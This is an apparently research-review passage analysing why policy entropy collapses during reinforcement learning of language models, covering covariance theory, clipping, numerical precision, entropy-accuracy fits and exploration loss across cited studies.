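Cui and colleagues attribute the positive covariance early in training to the model's well-calibrated confidence, meaning that it is more often right where it is confident and its probabilities are a fair guide to how often it is correct. Such a model can safely exploit its confident responses, and training strengthens them further each time it does. In their on-policy run, the covariance shrank over time but stayed positive.

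Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation. The model tends to get correct answers from "safe" responses with relatively high probability, while exploratory responses are more likely to fail. Training then suppresses exploration, even though GRPO has no term that penalizes diversity.

Suppose the three tokens in the example begin three different approaches to a problem, each with some chance of ending in a correct answer. The chances below are invented for illustration, and the entropy changes are for the natural policy gradient.

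| Chance of success after the 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 token | Entropy change |
|---|---|
| 80%, 30%, 10% | $-0.16\eta$ |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 |
| 20%, 50%, 90% | $+0.13\eta$ |

In the first row, the model gives higher probability to tokens that are more likely to lead to a correct answer, and entropy falls. In the second, the choice of token doesn't affect the outcome, so the reward favors none of them. In the third, the model's most probable token is the least likely to lead to a correct answer, and entropy rises with training.

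GRPO compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt, so the argument from calibration requires that the likelier responses to a given problem be right more often. It is not enough for the model to be confident on problems it can solve and uncertain on those it cannot. This requirement is somewhat stronger than the usual notion of calibration, which concerns confidence across many questions.

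Some training methods make the correlation positive by design. *No Free Lunch* studies rewards that come from the model itself rather than from a checker. One of them is the average log-probability of the response's tokens, which gives higher rewards to responses the model is already likely to write. For responses of equal length, this reward is exactly proportional to log-probability, so the natural gradient theorem predicts that every update lowers entropy, whether or not the responses are correct. A checker that tends to reward likely responses also lowers entropy, but less reliably, because some likely responses are wrong.

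### Easy and hard prompts

If the covariance depends on how well the model's confidence matches its success, it should be smaller on problems the model struggles with. Cui and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, trained using GRPO without off-policy updates. They treated each whole response as one action, divided its log-probability by its length, and calculated the covariance within the group of responses to each prompt. They then sorted the prompts into three difficulty levels by the model's accuracy.

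The covariance was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones. Cui and colleagues explain that on hard prompts, the model's high-probability responses do not reliably receive higher rewards than its other responses.

One possible cause is a closer match between probability and success on easy prompts. The log-probabilities of the responses could also be more spread out on those prompts, or the factor $p_a$ in the ordinary policy gradient could be larger. Larger differences in reward cannot be the cause, because GRPO scales the advantages in every mixed group to a standard deviation of 1. The comparison comes from only one model.

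The GRPO advantages for groups of eight suggest how a prompt's difficulty affects individual updates. On an easy prompt with seven correct responses, the one failure gets an advantage of −2.65, and penalizing it lowers entropy if it was an unlikely response. On a hard prompt with one correct response, the success gets +2.65, and rewarding it raises entropy if it was unlikely. Hard prompts are therefore a natural source of updates that raise entropy, but only if the group contains a correct response.

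### Updates that raise or preserve entropy

According to this theory, the policy gradient can raise or lower entropy depending on which actions earn the rewards, so the update rule alone does not cause collapse. Rewarding a rare action, for example, raises entropy. Entropy usually falls because the answers a language model is more likely to give to its training problems are mostly the better ones.

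Rewarding a rare action cannot raise entropy indefinitely, though. If the 0.05 token in the example remains the only one rewarded under the natural gradient, entropy rises to a peak of 1.02 nats, when the token's probability reaches the threshold of about 0.36. Further rewards then lower entropy. Whether a rare strategy can reach the threshold over many updates depends on how often the model samples it.

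The two update rules also differ when several answers are correct. Suppose the 0.70 and 0.25 tokens both lead to correct answers and only the 0.05 token is wrong. The natural gradient gives both correct tokens the same advantage, so their logits rise equally. The 0.70 token stays 2.8 times as likely as the 0.25 token, and as the wrong token disappears, entropy approaches 0.58 nats. The ordinary gradient multiplies each advantage by the token's probability, so the 0.70 token's logit rises 2.8 times as much as the 0.25 token's. Under the ordinary gradient, an approach can therefore become less likely relative to an equally correct one because the model used it less often to begin with.

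Hao and colleagues found that entropy collapsed rapidly when they trained a model with GRPO on only the correct responses, but remained high when they trained on only the incorrect ones. They argue that most sampled tokens have high probability, so penalties fall mostly on these tokens and flatten the distribution. This difference does not follow from the averages above. If only the 0.70 token in the example is correct, rewarding it whenever it appears lowers entropy by $0.089\eta$ on average, and penalizing the other two whenever they appear lowers it by the same amount. To first order, both kinds of training should reduce entropy if likely answers are more often right. The observed difference probably comes from something this calculation leaves out, such as shared parameters or repeated updates on the same batch.

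## How well does the covariance explanation fit real training runs?

The covariance explanation matches the overall trend of entropy in real training runs, but it predicts the effect of individual updates poorly. It also leaves out clipping, which can lower entropy even when the rewards are random.

### Covariance and entropy over a whole run

Cui and colleagues tested their theorem for the ordinary policy gradient in an on-policy run on Qwen2.5-7B by comparing the average covariance with the drop in entropy at each step. They used the same run to compare easy and hard prompts.

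The two curves had similar shapes. Entropy fell quickly at first, while the covariance was large, and then more slowly as the covariance settled at a lower but still positive level.

The paper's abstract says the values "matched exactly", but the main text claims only "highly similar dynamics", and the evidence fits the more cautious wording. The researchers compared the shapes of the curves but did not test whether the covariance predicts the size of each drop in entropy. Two quantities that both start high and shrink as training settles will look alike even if neither causes the other. The test also measures a slightly different quantity from the one in the theorem, because it divides each response's log-probability by the response's length.

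### A few tokens with extreme scores

To see which tokens matter most, Cui and colleagues gave each token in a batch a score:

$$c_i = \big(\log p_i - \overline{\log p}\big)\big(A_i - \bar{A}\big)$$

The bars stand for averages over all tokens in the batch. The average score is the batch's version of the covariance in the natural gradient theorem. The table shows the scores for Qwen2.5-7B at the first training step, and the last column gives each group's mean score multiplied by that group's share of the tokens.

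| Tokens, ranked by score | Mean score | Contribution to the batch average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 | 0.001 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 | 0.006 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 | 0.028 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 | 0.070 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 | 0.076 |
| All | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that a small group of outlier tokens plays a dominant part in entropy collapse. The top 0.2% of tokens contribute about twice the batch average, but the top half contributes 0.076, so the bottom half must contribute about −0.073. The covariance is the small difference left after these two sums nearly cancel, so a 4% change in either sum could double it or reduce it to zero.

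The highest scores almost certainly belong to unlikely tokens in incorrect responses. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so a likely token's log-probability can be only slightly above the average. If the batch had an entropy of 0.366 nats per token, the starting value for the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average log-probability would be about −0.366. Even a token with a probability of 1 and an advantage of +2.65 would score only 0.97, while a token with a probability of 0.002 and an advantage of −1 would score about 5.8. The extreme end of the table therefore mostly reflects the suppression of unusual mistakes rather than the reinforcement of usual answers.

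These scores probably exaggerate how much such tokens lower entropy, because they give the effect of a single sample under the natural gradient, not the ordinary one. In the earlier three-token example, the token with probability 0.05 would score 3.5 times as high as the token with probability 0.25 if both had the same negative advantage. But under the ordinary gradient, penalizing the 0.05 token once would lower entropy slightly less than penalizing the 0.25 token.

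Jin and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by removing the gradients of a small share of tokens. With four updates per batch, final entropy was 0.018 nats when they removed none, 0.209 when they removed tokens with high covariance, and 0.058 when they removed the same share at random from tokens with positive advantages. Covariance is therefore a useful guide to which tokens to leave out. But the comparison does not isolate its effect, because the two groups of removed tokens probably also differed in the sign of their advantages, since the tokens with the highest covariance come mostly from incorrect responses.

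### Weak correlations from step to step

Jin and colleagues also checked whether the covariance predicts the change in entropy at each step. They reran their experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, recorded the covariances from both theorems, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each covariance and the drop in entropy. This coefficient is 1 if a larger covariance always goes with a larger drop, and near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

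They did this for five training setups. Two were GRPO, one with a single update per batch and one with four. The other three also used four updates but excluded or reweighted tokens according to the sign of their advantages. Both the covariances and the entropy changes fluctuated noticeably, and the absolute values of the correlations were "generally small".

This result does not directly contradict the one from Cui and colleagues, because a theory can capture the trend over a whole run and still predict poorly which of two neighboring steps lowers entropy more. But it shows that the evidence for the theory is weaker than the similar curves suggest.

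Jin and colleagues suspect that the optimizer is responsible. The theorems assume plain gradient descent, which moves each parameter in proportion to its current gradient. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and its square, then divides the first average by the square root of the second. With common settings, the latest gradient makes up only a tenth of the first average, so most of each step comes from earlier batches. The division also means that parameters with small gradients can move about as far as those with large ones. The current batch's covariance may therefore be a poor predictor of the update that follows. Comparing the two optimizers on the same model could test this hypothesis.

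Noise is another possible cause. In the run with one update per batch, entropy fell by about 0.25 nats in total. Spread over several hundred steps, that would be less than 0.001 nats per step. Each step uses different prompts, and the model is more uncertain on some prompts than on others, which could easily hide a change that small. The covariance would be noisy too, since it is the small difference between two large sums.

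### Shared parameters and pooled tokens

The tabular assumption is another possible source of error. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive a more general formula without it, for an update from a single context:

$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a,a'}\big[A(a)\,L(a')\;u(a)\cdot u(a')\big]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are two independent draws from the next-token distribution, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $L(a')$ is the log-probability of $a'$ minus the average log-probability. The vector $u(a)$ is the gradient of the log-probability of $a$ with respect to the model's parameters. The product $u(a) \cdot u(a')$ measures how much a step that makes $a$ more likely also makes $a'$ more likely.

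If this product is zero for every pair of different tokens, only the terms with $a = a'$ remain. The entropy change is then proportional to the average of the product of advantage, centered log-probability and probability, which is very close to the simple covariance formula. In a real network, tokens with similar uses, such as "Then" and "Next", may well have overlapping gradients, so rewarding one would also raise the probability of the other, an effect the simple formula omits.

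Even the general formula covers only how the update from a context changes the entropy in that same context. A batch of 4,096 responses with 1,000 tokens each contains about four million contexts, and the update from each can shift the probabilities in all the others.

The per-token score can also get the direction of the entropy change wrong, because it compares a token with the average token in the whole batch, while the theorem compares it with the alternatives in the same context. Suppose the model can choose among 17 tokens at some position, one with a probability of 0.20 and sixteen with 0.05 each. The entropy is 2.72 nats and the threshold $e^{-H}$ is 0.066, so rewarding the 0.20 token lowers entropy. But the token's log-probability, −1.61, is below a batch average of −0.366, so its score is negative, which wrongly implies that rewarding it raises entropy. Such errors are most likely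 at positions with many options, where the model's choice may matter most for exploration.

### Rewards with a known covariance

Another way to test the theory is to use rewards for which the covariance is known in advance. *No Free Lunch* proves that three rewards based on the model's own confidence each lower policy entropy. The first is the average log-probability reward described earlier, which makes the covariance positive. The second is the negative of the average token entropy. The third, self-certainty, measures how far the next-token distributions are from uniform. The proofs for self-certainty and average log-probability assume a tabular softmax policy, and the one for log-probability also assumes the natural gradient.

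The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with these rewards on 7,500 math problems. The results fit the prediction. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often appear where the model is uncertain, became less frequent. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, and in some runs the responses suddenly became much shorter.

This is a weak test of the covariance theory, though, because a reward for low token entropy should lower entropy under any working optimizer, whether or not the theory is right. Word counts are also only indirect evidence of entropy.

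Random rewards are a harder test. They are unrelated to what the model wrote, so their expected covariance with log-probability is zero, and the theory predicts no systematic change in entropy. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on random rewards with the usual 20% clipping limits, and entropy fell. It also fell in Llama and Olmo models, and the random rewards could not have been the cause.

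### Clipping as a separate cause

Park and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to clipping. With a 20% limit, a rewarded token that starts at a probability of 0.01 loses its gradient above 0.012. A token that starts above 0.83 never reaches the limit, because a 20% increase would take its probability above 1. The upper limit therefore stops rare tokens from gaining much probability, which would raise entropy, while the most likely tokens can keep gaining it.

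The lower limit has the opposite effect. It mainly protects rare tokens, which helps to keep entropy up. It stops a penalized token that began at 0.01 from losing much more probability once it is below 0.008. A token that began at 0.90 has a limit of 0.72 but is much less likely to reach it. If each token's logit falls by 0.25, the first drops to 0.0078, which is below its limit, while the second drops only to 0.875.

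Park and colleagues prove these opposite effects for a tabular softmax policy after one small update, provided that the sampled token dominates the distribution. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the proof requires that token to have a probability of at least 98.6%. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the leading token had a probability of 99% or more at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most positions, but not the uncertain ones that contribute most of the entropy. When the researchers started from an untrained model, whose probabilities are nearly equal, random rewards left entropy roughly constant. This supports their claim that the effect depends on the uneven distributions of trained models.

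They also tested the effect with AdamW and shared parameters, using Qwen2.5-3B and real GRPO advantages. After one ordinary update, they copied the model and optimizer state, then repeated the next update with different clipping settings. They measured entropy on the same text each time, which removes the noise from changing prompts.

| Change | Effect on entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Adding the lower limit | +0.0005 to +0.0006 |
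| Adding the upper limit | −0.0015 to −0.0016 |
| Adding both limits | about −0.0009 |

Both clipping limits changed entropy in the predicted direction, and the upper limit had the larger effect. The first-order theory can therefore predict the correct direction under AdamW, at least for the effect of clipping in a single update. This makes it less likely that the optimizer explains all of the weak correlations, although AdamW could still distort the size of the entropy changes.

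Clipping and real rewards both affect entropy, and clipping alone does not explain why it falls. When Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit and kept the lower one at 20%, entropy rose with random rewards. Under the same settings, entropy still fell in a somewhat larger model trained with real rewards for correct answers.

Jin and colleagues varied the limits in their runs with four updates per batch.

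| Limit on increases | Limit on decreases | Final entropy (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.018 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.016 |
| 20% | 12% | 0.047 |
| None | None | 0.067 |
| 28% | 20% | 0.539 |

Compared with the standard setting in the first row, changing either limit alone moved entropy in the predicted direction. The sizes of these changes are harder to explain. The run without clipping had no upper limit, yet it ended with far lower entropy than the run with a 28% upper limit, probably because it had no lower limit either. However, changing the lower limit had only a small absolute effect when the upper limit was 20%, so the effect of each limit seems to depend on the other.

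The table also shows that clipping is not necessary for a large fall in entropy. Without clipping, entropy still dropped by 82% from its value before training. It also fell in the run with one update per batch, where clipping never takes effect.

### Training on only positive or only negative advantages

Jin and colleagues argue that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. To test this, they trained one model only on tokens with non-negative advantages and another only on tokens with non-positive advantages, again with four updates per batch. The first model's final entropy was 0.015 nats and the second's was 0.884, compared with 0.018 for ordinary GRPO. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on only correct or only incorrect responses.

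Like Hao and colleagues, Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the model sampling likely tokens most often. Wang and colleagues prove that this cannot be the full explanation, at least to first order and for on-policy samples.

Clipping could account for at least part of the difference. The upper limit applies only to positive advantages and lowers entropy, while the lower limit applies only to negative advantages and raises it. Each run was therefore subject to only one of the limits. Three of the four updates per batch were off-policy, so the limits could take effect. Nobody has tested this explanation directly in these experiments. Repeating both runs with one update per batch would test it, because any remaining difference could not come from clipping.

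An experiment by Jin and colleagues also makes the role of negative advantages less clear. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only non-positive advantages, the average probabilities of its correct and incorrect responses both increased. Higher token probabilities usually mean lower entropy, so penalizing sampled tokens may not make every model more random.

### Numerical precision

Rounding in the training software can also affect entropy. Many training programs store the model's outputs in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant decimal digits. Petrenko and colleagues point out that common software rounds the log-probabilities to this format before calculating the probability ratio used for clipping.

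For a token with a probability of 0.01, the log-probability is about −4.6, and neighboring bfloat16 values are 0.031 apart. The ratio compares two rounded log-probabilities, each of which may be off by up to half that amount, so it can be wrong by about 3%. The spacing is 64 times finer for a token with a probability of 0.90, so rounding affects rare tokens most.

Petrenko and colleagues prove that these errors make the ratio slightly too high on average, because the exponential function enlarges upward errors more than downward ones. A rewarded token then reaches the upper limit too early, and a penalized token reaches the lower limit too late. Both effects reduce entropy, and together they are equivalent to tightening the upper limit and loosening the lower one, the opposite of Clip-Higher.

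However, the average bias is tiny. It would be about 0.01% for a token with a probability of 0.01 if the two rounding errors are independent. The proof gives the direction of the effect but does not show that it is large enough to matter. The measurements are more persuasive. Tokens reached the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often with 16-bit rounding than with full precision.

Petrenko and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Entropy collapsed with the standard software settings, but rose rapidly after they fixed the rounding and switched training to float16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing. They conclude that some earlier reported collapses may have been artifacts of numerical precision. Because they made both changes together, this comparison does not show how much each contributed. Float16 also reduces the mismatch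 between the program that generates the rollouts and the one that trains the model, which could affect entropy in other ways.

Rounding in the clipping ratio cannot explain every fall in entropy, because entropy also falls in runs that never clip. Petrenko and colleagues also trained models with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt and takes a single step per batch. GRPO, with repeated updates, reduced entropy by nearly 90%. RLOO reduced it considerably less, but Petrenko and colleagues note that the drop can still be meaningful when the base model's confidence already matches the rewards well, as the covariance theory predicts.

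## Does performance level off because entropy runs out?

Entropy loss is at most part of the reason performance levels off. In runs without entropy control, accuracy follows entropy closely enough for a simple formula to predict one from the other. But accuracy also rises in runs that keep entropy near its starting value, and runs with the same entropy can differ in accuracy.

### A formula linking accuracy to entropy

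Cui and colleagues found that accuracy on their validation problems followed

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $R$ is accuracy, $H$ is policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are coefficients fitted to each model and type of task. (A summary box in the paper puts $b$ inside the exponential. This must be a misprint, because the ceiling given in the same box only follows from the version above.)

Since $e^H$ is the effective number of options per token, accuracy rises by the same amount for every equal reduction in that number. The coefficient $a$ sets the size of the gain, and $b$ sets the height of the curve. $e^H$ reaches its minimum of 1 at zero entropy, so the highest possible accuracy is $b - a$, not $b$.

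The following example uses invented coefficients, $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.9$, which give a ceiling of 50%.

| Entropy (nats per token) | $e^H$ | Accuracy | Points below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.65 | 24.1% | 25.9 |
| 0.20 | 1.22 | 41.1% | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 47.9% | 2.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% | 0 |

The accuracy gained per nat of entropy lost changes fairly little along this curve. Losing 0.01 nats adds 0.66 percentage points at an entropy of 0.50 and 0.42 points at 0.05. Progress stops mainly because almost no entropy is left. Cui and colleagues therefore describe the model as trading entropy for reward, and expect little gain from further training once the entropy is gone.

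At low entropy, the exponential curve is nearly a straight line. Between 0 and 0.366 nats, the starting entropy in the runs by Jin and colleagues, the curve deviates from a straight line by less than 5% of the total change in accuracy.

### How well the formula predicts

The formula fits over 200 data points well with only two coefficients. The fit held for all the model families, model sizes and tasks that Cui and colleagues tried, and also for instruction-tuned models.

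They then tested whether the relationship fitted early in training holds later. For the Qwen2.5 models, they fitted $a$ and $b$ on the first 36 training steps and used them to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.9 percentage points in math and 1.2 in programming. For the final step alone, it was 0.5 points in math and 1.9 in programming.

These errors are small, but the formula doesn't include time, so predicting accuracy at a later step requires knowing the entropy at that step or assuming it will be near zero. The test therefore shows that the relationship between entropy and accuracy stays stable during a run, but not that the first 36 steps can be used to predict how fast entropy will fall. Cui and colleagues also don't report how well a formula without entropy, such as a curve of accuracy against training steps, would have done.

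The coefficients seem to depend more on the model and the training data than on the algorithm. Qwen2.5-7B followed the same curve under GRPO, RLOO and PRIME, which adds learned rewards for intermediate steps. Across the Qwen2.5 family, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. In principle, developers could use this pattern to estimate a large model's performance ceiling from runs on smaller ones.

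### Prediction and cause

A close fit does not show that losing entropy makes a model more accurate, because training changes both. Suppose a problem consists of one choice between a right and a wrong answer, and the model picks the right one with probability $p$, which is therefore its accuracy. If training raises $p$ from 0.70 to 0.90 and then 0.99, entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.33 and then 0.06 nats. Any algorithm that raises $p$ moves the model along the same curve of accuracy against entropy. Entropy predicts accuracy perfectly in this example only because both depend on $p$.

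In the *No Free Lunch* experiments, rewarding the model for confidence helped only briefly. If lowering entropy itself improved accuracy, confidence rewards should have worked about as well as rewards for correct answers.

It is more plausible that a lack of entropy stops further learning. If a model has become 99% sure of a wrong answer, about 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain only that answer, and GRPO gets no gradient from them. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) gives a more general result for softmax policies:

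$$\|\nabla V\| \le 2H$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward. The length of its gradient is at most twice the entropy, so the gradient approaches zero as the entropy does.

This result does not fully explain the plateau. A small gradient can mean that the model is stuck, but it can also mean that the model has already learned what it can from the problems. AdamW can also produce fairly large updates from small gradients.

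Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the relationship between entropy and performance. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) accepts the exponential formula and cites a similar limit on the gradient to argue that collapse harms final performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to conflicting findings, in which some researchers improved performance by deliberately minimizing entropy while others warn against its collapse, and asks whether entropy affects performance directly at all.

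### Training with entropy held near its starting value

Jin and colleagues tested this more directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a self-adjusting entropy bonus. They set a threshold at the model's entropy before training, 0.366 nats. While entropy was below the threshold, the bonus was active and its weight grew by a fixed amount at each step. Otherwise, the bonus was off and its weight shrank. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the threshold.

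Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose throughout training and ended slightly above that of the collapsed run. The table compares the run with ordinary GRPO at four updates per batch. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and each score is the average of 64 responses per problem.

| | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Entropy held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy (nats per token) | 0.366 | 0.018 | 0.309 |
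| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 31.4% | 34.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.8% | 14.9% | 18.7% |
| MATH500 | 43.8% | 72.1% | 74.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 75.4% | 68.5% |
| Minerva Math | 14.4% | 31.1% | 31.7% |
| Average of the five math tests | 20.4% | 45.0% | 45.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.6% | 12.4% | 6.3% |
| IF-Eval | 22.7% | 29.8% | 29.7% |

The model more than tripled its accuracy on AIME 2024 without a large lasting loss of entropy. However, it beat the collapsed run by only 2.6 percentage points, which is less than one of the test's 30 problems, and the two runs' math averages are almost the same.

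A rough calculation shows how far this result is from the formula. A curve through the start and end of the ordinary GRPO run has $a \approx 0.58$ and $b \approx 1.04$. The next table lists the average math accuracy that this curve predicts for other runs from their final entropy.

| Run | Final entropy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.7% | 44.8% |
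| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| Entropy held up | 0.309 | 25.0% | 45.4% |

For the run with the entropy bonus, the prediction is 20 points too low. This does not refute the fits by Cui and colleagues, who only claim that the formula holds without entropy control. But it shows that the relationship between entropy and accuracy can change with the training method, which would be strange if a model could gain accuracy only by losing entropy. For the run with one update per batch, which had no entropy control, the prediction is still more than 5 points too low. However, a curve through two points is much cruder than the original fits.

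The experiment also provides little evidence that a lack of entropy caused the plateau. The run that kept most of its entropy ended only 0.4 points above the collapsed one on average, and the gap should have been much larger if a lack of entropy were the cause.

However, Jin and colleagues controlled only the average entropy per token, which varied wording alone can maintain. Their run therefore doesn't rule out that accuracy levels off because a more specific kind of variety runs out.

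### Correlations that differ by task

Jin and colleagues also calculated Spearman correlations between entropy and performance on each benchmark. If accuracy always rose as entropy fell, as in the formula, every correlation with average accuracy would be −1.

| Benchmark | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
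| MATH500 | +0.09 | +0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | +0.59 |
| Minerva Math | −0.15 | +0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval | +0.63 | −0.32 |

The correlation between entropy and accuracy was close to −1 only on LiveCodeBench. On IF-Eval, it was strong but positive. The models were trained only on math, so neither benchmark tests the kind of problem they were learning to solve. On the math tests, the correlations with average accuracy were weak to moderate, positive in some cases and negative in others.

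Weak correlations are partly expected after accuracy levels off, because entropy keeps falling while small random changes in accuracy determine the ranking. That cannot explain why the correlation is strongly negative on one benchmark and clearly positive on another. A single entropy value is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do on a new task.

The choice of metric also matters. Pass@64 rose with entropy on all five math tests, which suggests that models with more varied responses solve more problems when given many attempts, even if their average response is no better.

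### Steering entropy along a chosen curve

Cui and colleagues developed two methods for raising entropy and could adjust its level by changing the settings. They saw no relationship between that level and the model's performance, and they leave open whether an optimal level exists. This fits poorly with the idea that entropy alone determines accuracy. The timing of the fall in entropy could still matter more than the level.

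In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested different timings with a method called Entrocraft, which compares the entropy of each batch with a target range. It discards rollouts with positive advantages if entropy is too low and those with negative advantages if entropy is too high, then trains on the rest. The method relies on the observation by Hao and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues that training on only incorrect responses keeps entropy high.

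Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on up to 400,000 math samples with three entropy schedules. One held the target at 0.5 nats. The other two started with a target range of 0.6–0.7 and lowered it to 0.1–0.2, either linearly or along a cosine curve. With the fixed target, entropy began to fluctuate sharply after about 200,000 samples, and performance dropped. The runs with declining schedules stayed stable and kept improving, and the linear one did slightly better.

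Li and colleagues attribute the instability to a shortage of mistakes. As the model improves, fewer rollouts have negative advantages, so each step that raises entropy depends on only a few responses. This makes high entropy harder to maintain safely.

The next table compares ordinary GRPO with Entrocraft on the declining linear schedule, using average accuracy over 32 responses per problem.

| Training samples | MATH500, GRPO | MATH500, Entrocraft | AIME 2025, GRPO | AIME 2025, Entrocraft |
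|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 76.9% | 9.9% | 13.1% |
| 200,000 | 75.4% | 78.9% | 10.1% | 14.2% |
| 300,000 | 75.6% | 79.3% | 9.6% | 14.8% |
| 400,000 | 76.6% | 79.9% | 9.4% | 16.2% |

GRPO had nearly stopped improving by 100,000 samples, while Entrocraft gained another 3 points on each test. This result is better evidence than the run by Jin and colleagues that early collapse limits later progress, because the training was long enough for a plateau to matter. The best schedule still ended at low entropy, so the benefit seems to come from losing entropy slowly rather than keeping it.

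The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a separate experiment with 100,000 training questions, Entrocraft scored 16.5% on AIME 2025, more than the long run reached after 400,000 samples. Differences of a few points on this test may therefore be weak evidence. Entrocraft also changes which responses the model learns from, which could affect accuracy independently of entropy. A run that discarded the same number of responses at random would help separate the effect of entropy from the effect of training on fewer responses.

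Li and colleagues conclude from their theory that changes in entropy are not directly tied to performance. In their account, a model can become more accurate while its entropy stays stable or rises, depending on which rollouts contribute to the update.

### Entropy in large-scale training runs

The largest study of this question predicts final performance without using entropy. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one processor. They fitted accuracy on held-out problems to an S-shaped curve:

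$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling. Half of the total gain has occurred when $C$ reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the rise is. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000.

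Entropy fell in all of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, but it did not reliably indicate how well a model would do. They compared runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. Entropy was almost the same in both at each training step, but the run with larger batches did much better on other tests throughout. Its fitted ceiling was also higher, at 64.5% compared with 61.0%, and this 3.5-point difference exceeds the study's 2-point error margin.

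With the same coefficients, the formula from Cui and colleagues gives equal accuracy at equal entropy, so it cannot describe both runs. However, the runs are compared at the same training step, when the run with larger batches had used more data. Both runs also used a newer training method than the GRPO runs on which the formula is based. The result shows that batch size can affect performance without a visible change in entropy, but it does not show that entropy never matters.

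When Khatri and colleagues increased the limit on response length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the fitted ceiling also rose, from 61.0% to 64.5%. Because the ceiling changes with batch size and response length, the model and its training data alone do not determine it.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such curves. In its simplified theory, a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. After an early phase, its success rate with each valid strategy stays constant. Further gains come only from choosing valid strategies more often, so accuracy levels off when the model almost always chooses a valid one.

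Performance can level off without entropy running out. Suppose a model starts with ten equally likely strategies, four of them valid, and training removes the six invalid ones while keeping the valid ones equally likely. The entropy over strategies falls from 2.30 to 1.39 nats and then stops falling. Accuracy has reached its limit, but the model still uses four different strategies.

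## What does a low-entropy model stop exploring?

As entropy falls, a model stops producing many of its less likely responses, including some correct ones. It can still solve most problems with more common responses. On a minority of problems, only the rare responses were correct, so the model fails even with hundreds of attempts. Tests that allow many attempts per problem usually show that reinforcement learning leaves the model unable to solve more problems than it newly enables it to solve. Average token entropy is a poor measure of this loss because it also counts variety in wording and in wrong answers.

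### The feedback loop

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own samples, so a loss of variety can reinforce itself. Similar rollouts tend to earn similar rewards, and when all the rewards in a group are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If a model solves a problem half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts are all correct or all wrong. At a success rate of 90%, the share is 43%. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* that groups with identical rewards are common in ordinary GRPO, and that on some problems the probability may concentrate on a wrong line of reasoning, so that nearly every rollout fails.

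When every response in a group earns the same reward, the probabilities of the alternative tokens don't change. They fall when the rewards differ, and *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. Rewarding the leading token lowers the probability of all the others. Penalizing a wrong token raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the leading token also gains the most in that case.

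In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, suppose the model samples the 0.25 token and the rollout gets an advantage of −1. With a step size of 0.1, the 0.70 token rises to 0.727, while the 0.05 token falls to 0.049. The rare token loses probability even though the model did not sample it, and even if it would have led to a correct answer.

The rarer an approach becomes, the fewer chances training has to reward it. An approach with a 5% chance per response appears at least once in 34% of groups of eight responses. At 1% it appears in 8% of groups, and at 0.1% in fewer than 1%.

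The loop makes recovery from this contraction slow and unlikely, but still possible. A softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability, and a lone success among eight rollouts gets a large advantage (+2.65). Wang, Li and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the contraction irreversible.

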